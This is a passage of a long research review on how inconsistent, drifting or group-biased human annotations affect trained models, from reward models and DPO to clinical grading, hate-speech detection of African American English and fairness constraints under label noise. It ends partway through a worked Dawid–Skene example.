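Accuracy fell for all five groups on OpenBookQA and for about half the groups on the other two datasets. Uneven contributions from writers can't fully explain this difference, since CommonsenseQA depended even more on its busiest writers than OpenBookQA did. Some test groups also had only about 45 questions, so chance alone could move their results by several points.

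Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They removed one of the busiest writers from the training data, then put back 10% to 30% of that person's examples. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which would be unlikely if the questions were just harder. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. BERT could also identify the busiest CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

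But these annotators wrote the examples, and a model can learn a person's vocabulary and sentence structure much more easily than the habits of someone who only picks the better of two responses. The results therefore apply more directly to sample answers, such as those from Katya's project, than to preference votes. They also show lower accuracy on examples from new writers, which can occur without bias in any particular direction.

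### When each crew handles its own subject

A model normally can't reproduce the differences between its annotators, but it can if a company assigns a different group of annotators to each subject. The subject of a prompt then corresponds to a particular group, so the model can learn a different leaning for each subject.

Suppose crew A leans towards long responses by 0.5 and crew B leans towards short ones by the same amount. If both crews judged a random mix of prompts, their leanings would cancel. But if crew A judges all the medical prompts and crew B all the legal ones, the reward model learns a bonus of 0.5 for long medical responses and a penalty of 0.5 for long legal ones. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long medical response by about 150 and divides the odds of a long legal response by the same factor. Developers might conclude that people want more detail about medicine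 than about law, even though the two crews would have disagreed in the same way about either subject.

A check for length bias across the whole dataset would miss the problem, because long responses win half of all comparisons if the two crews do equal amounts of work. Mixing the crews a little helps only slightly. If each crew supplied 10% of the labels on the other's subject, the bonus for long medical responses would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40.

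Some division of labour is unavoidable, since only people who speak Urdu can judge answers in Urdu, and companies hire doctors to judge medical advice. Suppose that labels on Urdu responses favour a formal tone. This could reflect what most Urdu speakers want, or only the taste of the few people the contractor hired. To find out, a developer would need other Urdu speakers to judge the same responses. It isn't clear how often companies do this, or how often mistaking a few annotators' taste for a wider preference affects a chatbot.

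### Eleven consultants and the same 60 cases

Giving every annotator the same items removes the link between annotator and subject. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 hourly patient records by how ill the patient was, from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained only six numbers: the doses of two drugs, the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level, and the oxygen content of the air supplied.

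The researchers then trained 11 models, one on each consultant's grades. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the hour before a patient died.

The consultants' models agreed only weakly, with an average kappa between pairs of 0.255 and a range from −0.01 to 0.48. If the consultants had been interchangeable, their models should have given similar grades. Agreement was slightly higher for patients who were about to die (0.28) than for those who were about to leave (0.21). Other types of model gave comparable results, so the use of random forests didn't cause the disagreement.

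A consultant's personal grading habits can carry over into a model. For example, two of the consultants graded consistently enough for a model to predict their grades fairly well, but they used the scale differently.

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow records the consultant graded C | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Bern records the model graded C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Glasgow records the consultant graded E | 10.0% | 1.7% |
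| Bern records the model graded E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Consultant 8 gave the most serious grade, E, to only one of the 60 records, and the model trained on those grades rarely used it either. This bias runs in one direction and can affect decisions. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave an E to a patient about to die or an A to one about to leave. Consultant 8's model gave about 39 Es, so it could have identified at most about 39 of the 1,300 deaths.

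The main weakness of the study is its tiny training set. With only 60 records, a model might change considerably if the same consultant had graded 60 different ones. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared models trained on different consultants' grades, but to interpret a kappa of 0.255 we also need to know how closely two models would agree if they were trained on different records graded by the same consultant.

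The cross-validation scores allow a rough estimate of how often two models of the same consultant would agree. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of a consultant's grades and tested it on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 77%, depending on the consultant. If two models each had 64% accuracy, near the middle of that range, and their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the other four grades, they would agree on 0.64² + 0.36²/4 = 44% of records. If all five grades were equally common, chance agreement would be 20%, and kappa would be (0.44 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.30.

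That is barely higher than the 0.255 between different consultants. The estimate is probably too low, because models trained on the same person's grades would often make the same mistakes. Still, it suggests that the shortage of data could explain a good part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because the researchers note that the consultants' original grades for identical records differed about as much as the models' did.

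A better test would be to train models on many random samples of each consultant's 60 records, then compare agreement between models of the same consultant with agreement between models of different consultants. If models of the same consultant typically reached a kappa of 0.6, differences in the consultants' judgment would explain most of the spread. If they typically reached only 0.3, the size of the training set would explain most of it.

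Agreement between the models also depends on how their grades are turned into decisions. In a second test, the researchers used a simpler type of model, averaged its grades over a patient's last five hours and applied looser cut-offs for predicting death or discharge. Agreement about patients who died rose to 0.587, but agreement about those who were discharged was still only 0.284. Some of the models may therefore have ranked patients similarly but set different boundaries between grades.

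None of the models predicted patients' outcomes well. Consultant 1's model was correct for 566 of the 2,600 records, or 22%, while a model that always answered A would have been right half of the time. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the small training set and the rarity of E grades. The consultants had also judged how ill a patient was at one moment, not whether the patient would die within the hour.

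Combining the consultants' grades didn't solve the problem. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 scored 0.254 out of 1, while one trained on the majority grade of only the consultants whose grades were easiest to predict scored 0.438. So the choice of whose grades to combine can matter a great deal, even when all the annotators are experts.

For a chatbot company, this study is an extreme case because each model learned from one person. If a group of eight equally productive people had trained each model, the groups' average leanings would typically have differed about a third as much as the individuals' leanings did.

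### An eye-disease model that didn't favour its own graders

Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, found no sign that a model had learned its graders' personal standards. The model is designed to detect an advanced form of tissue loss in three-dimensional scans of the retina. It learned from 3,883 scans labelled by three trained graders at the Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem.

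A version of the model was tested on Hadassah patients whose scans weren't used to train it. It had a 97% chance of scoring a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it. The figure was 88% on scans from Houston clinics that a different team had graded. The drop alone doesn't show that the change of graders mattered, because the patients and some scanner settings had changed too.

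To separate the two, the researchers asked the Hadassah graders to judge 200 of the Houston scans. The two human teams agreed at a kappa of 0.65. The model's agreement was 0.57 with one team and 0.56 with the other. If it had learned habits specific to the Hadassah graders, it should have agreed with them noticeably more.

The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, with 90% confidence intervals of 0.42 to 0.72 for one team and 0.42 to 0.68 for the other. The model may also have made so many mistakes on the unfamiliar Houston scans that they hid a small tendency to follow its own graders' standards. Kappa also doesn't show whether the model and the Hadassah graders erred in the same direction, for example by reporting the condition too often.

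Even so, the difference from the Glasgow study makes sense. The retina graders used a published definition with measurable criteria, including damage more than 250 micrometres wide, and Hadassah regularly checked whether its graders agreed. The Glasgow consultants used a much looser scale, and each Glasgow model had 60 examples instead of thousands. Changing annotators probably matters least when a written standard leaves little to personal judgment, and deciding which response is more helpful is closer to the Glasgow task.

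### When standards shift between batches

Suppose a company first asks for thorough answers, and its annotators choose the more detailed response 80% of the time. It then changes the instructions to ask for brevity, and they choose the more detailed response only 20% of the time. If four-fifths of the labels date from before the change, the dataset as a whole shows this preference for detail:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

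Standard training doesn't account for when people made their choices, so the model learns a 68% preference for detailed answers. This matches neither set of instructions, and the policy keeps giving detailed answers, which the company no longer wants. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. The new preference would prevail only once more than half of the labels followed the new instructions.

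Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, simulated a change of annotators. They took 10,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and spread them randomly over 100 time steps. One existing reward model picked the preferred response in each pair until a different one replaced it at step 51, 66 or 81. They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat on the whole dataset with DPO and measured how often the trained model's implied scores matched the second reward model's choices.

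They compared ordinary DPO with a version in which label weights fall by 5% with each step into the past. If the change comes at step 81, the newer labels make up 20% of the data but about 65% of the total weight.

When the change came late and affected most pairs, ordinary DPO largely learned the old preferences and was up to about 20 percentage points less accurate than the weighted version. The researchers explain that ordinary DPO treats the change as label noise. By the new standard, the old labels are errors, and if they outnumber the new ones, the effective flip rate can exceed one half. A reversal of the instructions could push the rate that high, which random errors rarely do.

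A similar problem appeared when preferences changed gradually. In one test, the labels moved step by step from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO matched the final preferences about 55% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the weighted version. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference, so telling the model the date may not be enough.

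In another test, the labels shifted from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones, as they might if a company revised its priorities. The weighted version was over 10 points more accurate in this test.

However, these simulated changes were much larger than an ordinary change of staff is likely to cause. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO did as well as the weighted version when the two reward models disagreed on up to 70% of the pairs. Real annotators don't usually differ that much. In MultiPref, united experts and united crowdworkers disagreed on only 9.2% of pairs. The experiments show what could happen after a major change in instructions, and offer some reassurance about replacing one crew with another under the same instructions.

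This reassurance applies only to overall accuracy. Two groups of annotators might agree on nearly every pair in which one response is clearly better, but prefer different lengths or levels of caution when the responses are equally good. Replacing one group with the other could then noticeably change the policy's style while barely changing its accuracy.

### Annotators who learn or tire

Annotators' standards can also drift while the people and the instructions stay the same. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

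The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 in the first round to 1,816 in the last, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. Some changes had a clear direction. Annotators marked the "labeling" technique 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. The researchers think people were replacing vague impressions with more specific categories. If so, a model trained on the early labels would learn a bias that the annotators later corrected.

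The researchers tested the effect on language models in a small experiment. They measured how much each model's list of techniques overlapped with the annotators' majority labels for the dialogues from the middle of the study. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Model and method | Using first-round labels | Using last-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 3 examples in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.453 |
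| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 examples in the prompt | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the labels | 0.268 | 0.275 |

The later labels were slightly more useful, but the gains were at most 0.015 and were insignificant when the researchers accepted any technique that two of the five annotators had chosen. The later labels might also have scored better because they were closer to the conventions people had settled on by the middle of the study, rather than because they were more accurate. The researchers report only the overall match, so it's unclear whether the models, like the annotators, shifted towards "labeling".

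Annotators don't always agree more as they gain experience. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Over about two months, their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention.

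Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers examined. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Working speed and tweet length made little or no difference. But the wide gaps were more common in the later batches, when the students also had deadlines and tests, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue or lost interest. A kappa of 0.98 might also mean that the students sometimes worked side by side.

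Abdulmumin and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on the combined labels but didn't compare early batches with late ones, so their results don't show how the decline in agreement affects a model. Falling agreement alone also doesn't show whether the labels shifted in a particular direction, because the students could have become less careful in different ways.

Evidence from radiology suggests that annotators' judgments can shift in one direction, toward more false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read breast scans at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.74% of the healthy scans early in the morning but only 71.70% by late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy scans. This might reflect tiredness or a more cautious standard, and the figures don't show whether the radiologists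 also caught more cancers.

Attention checks may not catch this kind of change. Mou and colleagues also identified nine people who passed the checks for a set of everyday images but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so the cases don't show how common the problem is, and some of the drops could be due to chance.

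Mou and colleagues used such patterns to train systems that decide when to rely on a human expert. They didn't train a model on tired people's labels. If radiologists read a random mix of scans all morning, the extra false alarms would make a model report cancer somewhat too often in general. If a clinic always left one type of scan until last, the model could learn to report cancer too often on that type.

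## Whether inconsistent labels lead to unequal treatment of groups

Labelling errors can be concentrated in one group of people, just as they can in one type of scan. A model trained on those labels may then make worse decisions about that group, even if the errors don't lean in one direction and no majority of annotators has outvoted a minority. Experiments that deliberately add labelling errors show this clearly. The best evidence from real annotators concerns African American English, but it is better explained by annotators sharing a misreading of the dialect than by inconsistent labelling.

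### When one group's labels are noisier

Suppose a lender trains a model on records of which past applicants qualified for a loan, and accepts anyone who scores at least 70%. Two applicants from different groups each have a true 90% chance of qualifying. Random errors flipped 5% of the records in the first applicant's group and 30% in the second's. With enough data, the model learns the recorded share, r + (1 − 2r)p, as it does for preferences:

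first applicant: 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.86

second applicant: 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.66

The lender accepts the first applicant and rejects the second, although they are equally likely to qualify. Because 30% of labels in the second group are flipped, no score there can exceed 70%, so only someone certain to qualify could reach the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 50%, the lender accepts both, because flip rates below one half never move a score across that cut-off. The harm therefore depends on how the lender uses the scores.

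| True chance | Score with 5% flips | Score with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 80% | 77% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 34% |

If the lender ranks applicants instead, someone in the first group with an 80% true chance of repaying ranks above someone in the second with a 90% chance. Low cut-offs reverse the effect. A moderation filter that deletes every post with a toxicity score above 25% would keep a post from the first group that has a 10% chance of being toxic, but delete a post from the second group with the same chance.

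Within each group, either answer is equally likely to be flipped. But the flip rate differs between groups, so the noise is patterned. A model can learn the pattern only if it can tell the groups apart. If it can't, and the groups are equally large, it gives both applicants a score of 76% and the lender accepts both.

### Errors that favour one answer

Errors can also favour one outcome. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses "label bias" for systematic errors tied to a group, annotator, tool or protocol. Label bias does harm even at a cut-off of 50%. If annotators wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people in one group and never make the opposite mistake, people in that group with a 60% chance of being qualified will be labelled qualified only 48% of the time, which is below the cut-off.

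*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested such errors on eight prediction tasks. The researchers changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the trained models against the original labels. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models recognised deserving members of the advantaged group than of the disadvantaged group. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

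| Task | No added errors | 20% of labels changed | All changed | Group left out of training | Features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income), gender | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 | 0.93 |
| NIH medical images, gender | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (census data), race | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.68 |

Changing a fifth of the labels more than doubled the gap on the first two tasks but had no significant effect on the others. In Folktables, where race is hard to predict from the features, the models also became less likely to identify deserving members of the advantaged group, so the damage from the wrong labels was spread more evenly between the groups.

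Mislabelling the disadvantaged group usually mattered much more than leaving it out of training. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, the gap was slightly smaller without the group in six of the eight tasks, but only one of these differences was larger than its standard deviation.

In the most extreme condition, every favourable label in the group became unfavourable, so the labelling was not inconsistent. The 20% condition is closer to what inconsistent annotators might produce, but only if their errors all go against the same group.

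### Why small groups and rare cases can suffer more

Label errors may harm a small group more even when they are equally common in every group. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped labels uniformly at random and measured the effect on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it scores at 70% qualify. In every dataset, the flips changed the calibration error more for the smallest demographic group than for the largest, and having 5% of training labels wrong could make a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the smaller group has too few correct labels left for the model to learn its patterns. Large neural networks were less sensitive to the flips than simpler models.

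Wrong labels also distort the audits meant to catch unfairness. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the test labels in an income task and left the model unchanged, the model's measured calibration error changed by at least 20%. The effect was again larger for small groups, so an auditor might report a problem that the model doesn't have.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses networks that memorise their labels. Suppose random errors flip 30% of labels. If a type of case appears once in the training data, its only label has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it appears 25 times, wrong labels outnumber right ones only about 2% of the time. Memorised errors on common cases add more to a model's total error because those cases come up more often, but they are easier to repair. Liu proves that two standard corrections are very likely to improve predictions for common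 cases but have a real chance of making them worse for rare ones.

Phrases from a minority dialect may be rare in this sense. If so, random labeling errors would make the model less accurate on that dialect, but not necessarily biased against it.

### Fairness rules applied to noisy labels

Developers sometimes try to prevent unequal treatment by adding a rule to training. One rule requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model must accept the same share of qualified people in every group. A stricter rule also requires equal false positive rates, so the model must accept the same share of unqualified people in every group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows that these rules can make treatment less equal when one group's labels contain more errors, because developers have to calculate the rates from the recorded labels.

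Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a model accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. The first group's labels are all correct, but random errors flipped 30% of the second's. Among people in the second group whose records say "qualified", 30% actually aren't, so the model appears to accept only this share of qualified people:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%

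The developer sees 90% for one group and 66% for the other, although the model treats them identically. If the groups are otherwise alike and the model has no information about who belongs to which, the measured rates become equal only when the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes its decisions useless.

Wang and colleagues prove this for exact equality. In practice, developers allow a small gap, which weakens the effect. The researchers tested this on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts which of two income brackets a person is in. They flipped 30% of women's labels, left men's labels unchanged, and trained two models, one of which was required to have nearly equal true positive rates for women and men.

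| Measured on correct labels | Women, no rule | Women, with rule | Men, no rule | Men, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The rule narrowed the gap it targeted from 4.7 points to 1.8, but the model became less accurate for everyone. Men lost more than twice as much accuracy as women, even though the men's labels contained no added errors.

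A rule can also make a model look fair when it isn't. In a small constructed example, Wang and colleagues give one group correct labels and make a quarter of the other group's labels wrong. Under the rule, the model appears to recognise 50% of the qualified people in each group, but the true figures are 50% and 67%. Without the rule, a single model trained on the same data would classify everyone in the first group correctly and 83% of the second. With the rule, accuracy falls to 50% for the first group and stays at 83% for the second.

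For a model with equal measured rates in both groups, the researchers calculate the hidden gap as:

true gap = |measured true positive rate − measured false positive rate| × difference in error rates

The proof assumes that once a person's recorded label is known, their true label doesn't help predict the model's decision. This assumption is reasonable for a model that has memorised its labels, but not for decisions about new people. Suppose half of each group is qualified, labels are flipped at a rate of 5% in one group and 30% in the other, and the measured true and false positive rates are 60% and 40% in both groups. The formula gives a hidden gap of 5 points. Working backwards from the flip rates gives actual true positive rates of 61% and 75%, a gap of 14 points in favour of the noisier group. The main conclusion still holds, but the formula can badly understate the gap.

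Wang and colleagues also added label errors to five datasets at rates that differed by group, and trained models under the stricter rule. The gap in the table is the largest difference between groups in either rate, measured on correct labels.

| Dataset | Gap, clean training labels | Gap, noisy training labels | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 0.5 | 8.4 | 83.8% | 76.1% |
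| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 5.9 | 12.9 | 66.0% | 53.7% |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 0.4 | 7.2 | 60.2% | 52.2% |
| German credit, 2 groups | 0.7 | 2.7 | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Law school, 2 groups | 0.6 | 2.7 | 90.7% | 90.2% |

The error rates ranged from 10% to 55%, probably far higher than in most real datasets. Both sets of models also followed the fairness rule, so this comparison can't show how much harm came from the rule and how much from the noise. A milder test is more worrying because a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly notice the problem. Flipping only 10% of women's labels in the Adult data lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2%, but widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.9 points.

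### African American English in hate-speech data

All these researchers planted the errors themselves. The best-known evidence on errors made by real annotators comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and other abuse, and estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other.

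They then trained a classifier on each collection and checked how often it flagged tweets that annotators had considered harmless.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier wrongly says "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second classifier wrongly says "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy, first classifier | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Overall accuracy, second classifier | 81.4% | 82.7% |

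The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it flagged almost half of the harmless tweets in that dialect. This can happen if annotators labelled most tweets in the dialect offensive, because a classifier that nearly always predicts "offensive" will then usually match their labels. The difference also appeared in other data, a set of tweets from people who had stated their race. The classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by Black authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors.

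There is good evidence here that the labels were biased against African American English and that a trained model treated its speakers differently. The source of that bias is less certain. The first collection's creators searched for tweets using terms from a hate speech database, and African American English includes reclaimed words that such a search would pick up. Some of the correlation may come from how they chose the tweets.

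A second experiment isolates the annotators' influence. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The rate was 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

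The shift in one direction suggests that annotators without context shared a misreading of the dialect. Inconsistency could have added to the problem, since pairs of workers agreed only 76% of the time (kappa 0.48) on whether a tweet could offend anyone. But Sap and colleagues don't compare agreement between dialects, so it isn't clear whether labels for African American English were also noisier.

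More votes per tweet would help only if most annotators read the dialect correctly. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as annotators are added, the gap between groups in majority-vote labels approaches the gap in the true labels if enough annotators are competent. In small crowds, a majority vote can be more biased against a group than the individual annotators are, because biases in the same direction can build up.

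### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied which annotators judge posts this way. In their first study, 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. By that measure, beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation between annotators' average ratings. Race made a smaller difference. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

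In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, annotators' beliefs about race and about the harm of hate speech still predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts. Their own politics, gender and race are no longer among the significant results.

These are stable differences between people, not inconsistency. The link to a trained model is also weak. The researchers found that on anti-Black posts, the scores of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than those of other annotators. But we can't tell from this who labelled Perspective's training data, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings they collected.

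Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that annotators from different backgroundsltered in how often they called comments toxic, using a much larger set of labels for Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%, counting only comments that both groups had labelled. Women were stricter than men (16.4% and 12.1%), and people over 30 were stricter than younger ones (15.1% and 12.5%). The researchers also trained classifiers with a method that estimates these tendencies, and report that it improved classification. A stricter pool of annotators flags more comments from everybody, but it treats writers unequally only if it is especially strict about some groups' writing.

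### Reward models and dialect

Evidence from preference training is more recent. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used software to translate the texts into African American English, which they call African American Language, and checked whether the models still picked the preferred response. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

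The errors could matter to users. For example, one prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. In the original English, a reward model scored the refusal higher, but in the translated version it scored the response that gave a number higher.

Random errors or a shortage of examples could explain the lower accuracy, and the researchers show that African American English is rare in preference datasets. But the second test's results fit a consistent bias against the dialect, which random errors shouldn't produce. All 17 models scored responses lower when they were translated into African American English, even when the prompt was in the dialect too.

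The translations may partly explain this result, however. Speakers of the dialect who checked one of the two translation methods rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and a reward model may give unnatural text a lower score whatever its dialect. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, 6 models gave higher scores to mainstream English, 9 gave higher scores to African American English, and 2 showed no significant difference. This test is also inconclusive, because most of the texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models are rarely given.

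Mire and colleagues tested trained reward models, but they had no data on how consistent the annotators were and didn't train a chatbot on the models' scores. They note that not all speakers of a dialect want a chatbot to answer in it. In one study they cite, speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The reward models' lower accuracy is therefore easier to call a harm than their preference for mainstream replies.

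Elle also found stereotyped choices in reward models, but the stereotypes differed between models. A single prejudice shared by all annotators would not easily explain the differences.

### How little annotators' backgrounds explain

Several studies since 2023 suggest that balancing the annotator pool by background would remove less bias than a developer might expect. Balancing could remove much of the bias if annotators' backgrounds strongly shaped their labels.

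In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic content. Adding the annotators' demographic traits did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. In *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), models predicted disagreement much worse from demographic information alone than from demographics and text together, although adding a full set of traits to the text did help. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reports that race helps predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education don't. *Beyond Consensus* finds no consistent effect of demographics on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment or word similarity.

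Some earlier findings may also depend too heavily on a few individuals. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, and found significant effects of race and age. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the same ratings but accounted for some people being stricter than others regardless of background. They found that no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own, in either this dataset or a second one on hate speech.

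Each person gave about 50 ratings, so one lenient annotator can be mistaken for 50 independent pieces of evidence about a whole group. Suppose stable differences between people make up a tenth of the variation in ratings. The uncertainty about a group's average is then about 2.4 times as large as it would be if every rating came from a different person. In the original analysis, the estimated effect for Black annotators was 4.1 times its standard error. With this correction, it would be only 1.7 times, below the usual threshold of about 2.

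Maurer and colleagues use a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so effects they did not find may still exist. They did find clear effects for some combinations of annotator and text characteristics. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another dataset, women may have given higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. But when the researchers split that dataset's annotators into two random halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In a fourth dataset, the best predictors were whether annotators were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed, which comes close to asking them the same question twice.

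These results are compatible with real differences between groups. In the Wikipedia data, the 5-point gap between native and non-native speakers would account for only about 0.5% of the variation in individual labels if the groups were equally large. An annotator's first language is therefore almost useless for predicting a particular label, yet replacing one group with the other would change the share of comments marked toxic by almost a third.

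The contrary evidence also concerns the backgrounds of the annotators rather than those of the people they judge. If annotators of every background misread African American English in the same way, their demographics would explain none of their disagreement, but a classifier trained on their labels would still be unfair to people who speak that dialect.

### Where the evidence is weakest

For inconsistency to cause unequal treatment, annotators would have to be less consistent about one group, their errors would have to enter the labels, the model would have to learn the pattern, and its decisions would have to harm people. The step from labels to model has the strongest support, because researchers have deliberately added uneven errors to labels and measured the result. The last step has less support, because these studies count wrong predictions and don't track what happened to the people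 affected.

The first step is the weakest because none of the dialect studies had the same annotators label the same texts twice. The studies therefore can't show whether people contradict themselves more often when labeling African American English than when labeling mainstream English. Without that evidence, nobody can say how much of the unequal treatment comes from inconsistency.

A single study could test the whole chain from inconsistent labels to unequal treatment. Speakers of African American English would write matched pairs of posts in both dialects, and a panel of speakers would decide which posts are harmful. Ordinary annotators would then label the posts and relabel some of them two weeks later. If people contradicted themselves 10% of the time on one dialect and 15% on the other, researchers would need roughly 700 repeated judgments per dialect to detect the difference reliably,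 and more if a few annotators did most of the labeling.

The researchers would next train several classifiers on each of three sets of labels:

- the panel's own labels, as a baseline
- the panel's labels with random flips, at the rate measured for each dialect
- the average of many ordinary annotators' votes on each post

The second set contains inconsistency but no shared leaning, and the third contains the shared leaning with most of the inconsistency averaged out. If only the classifiers trained on the third set flagged more harmless posts in African American English than the baseline did, the cause would be a shared misreading. If the classifiers trained on the second set also flagged more, uneven inconsistency would be enough to cause the disparity by itself. A platform could then run the classifiers alongside its existing filter, without letting them delete anything, and count how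 many harmless posts from each group of users the classifiers would have removed.

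## Whether correcting for inconsistency removes the bias

Methods for correcting inconsistent labels all rely on assumptions about why people disagree. When those assumptions are right, a method can recover much of the information obscured by noise. But if most annotators share a bias, some of these methods strengthen it, because they classify the annotators who don't share it as unreliable.

### Estimating which annotators are reliable

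Majority voting counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They had medical records in mind, but the method works for any kind of label:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually from the majority vote.
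2. Treat the guesses as correct, and make an error table for each annotator that shows how often the person gives each label for each true answer.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, so that votes from people with low error rates count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara compare the same 100 pairs of responses. Each pair has a long response and a short one, and the long one is better in 50 pairs. All three make a few random mistakes. Ana and Ben are also impressed by the same long responses, so both wrongly choose the long one in the same 20 pairs.

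| Votes | Pairs where long is better | Pairs where short is better | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
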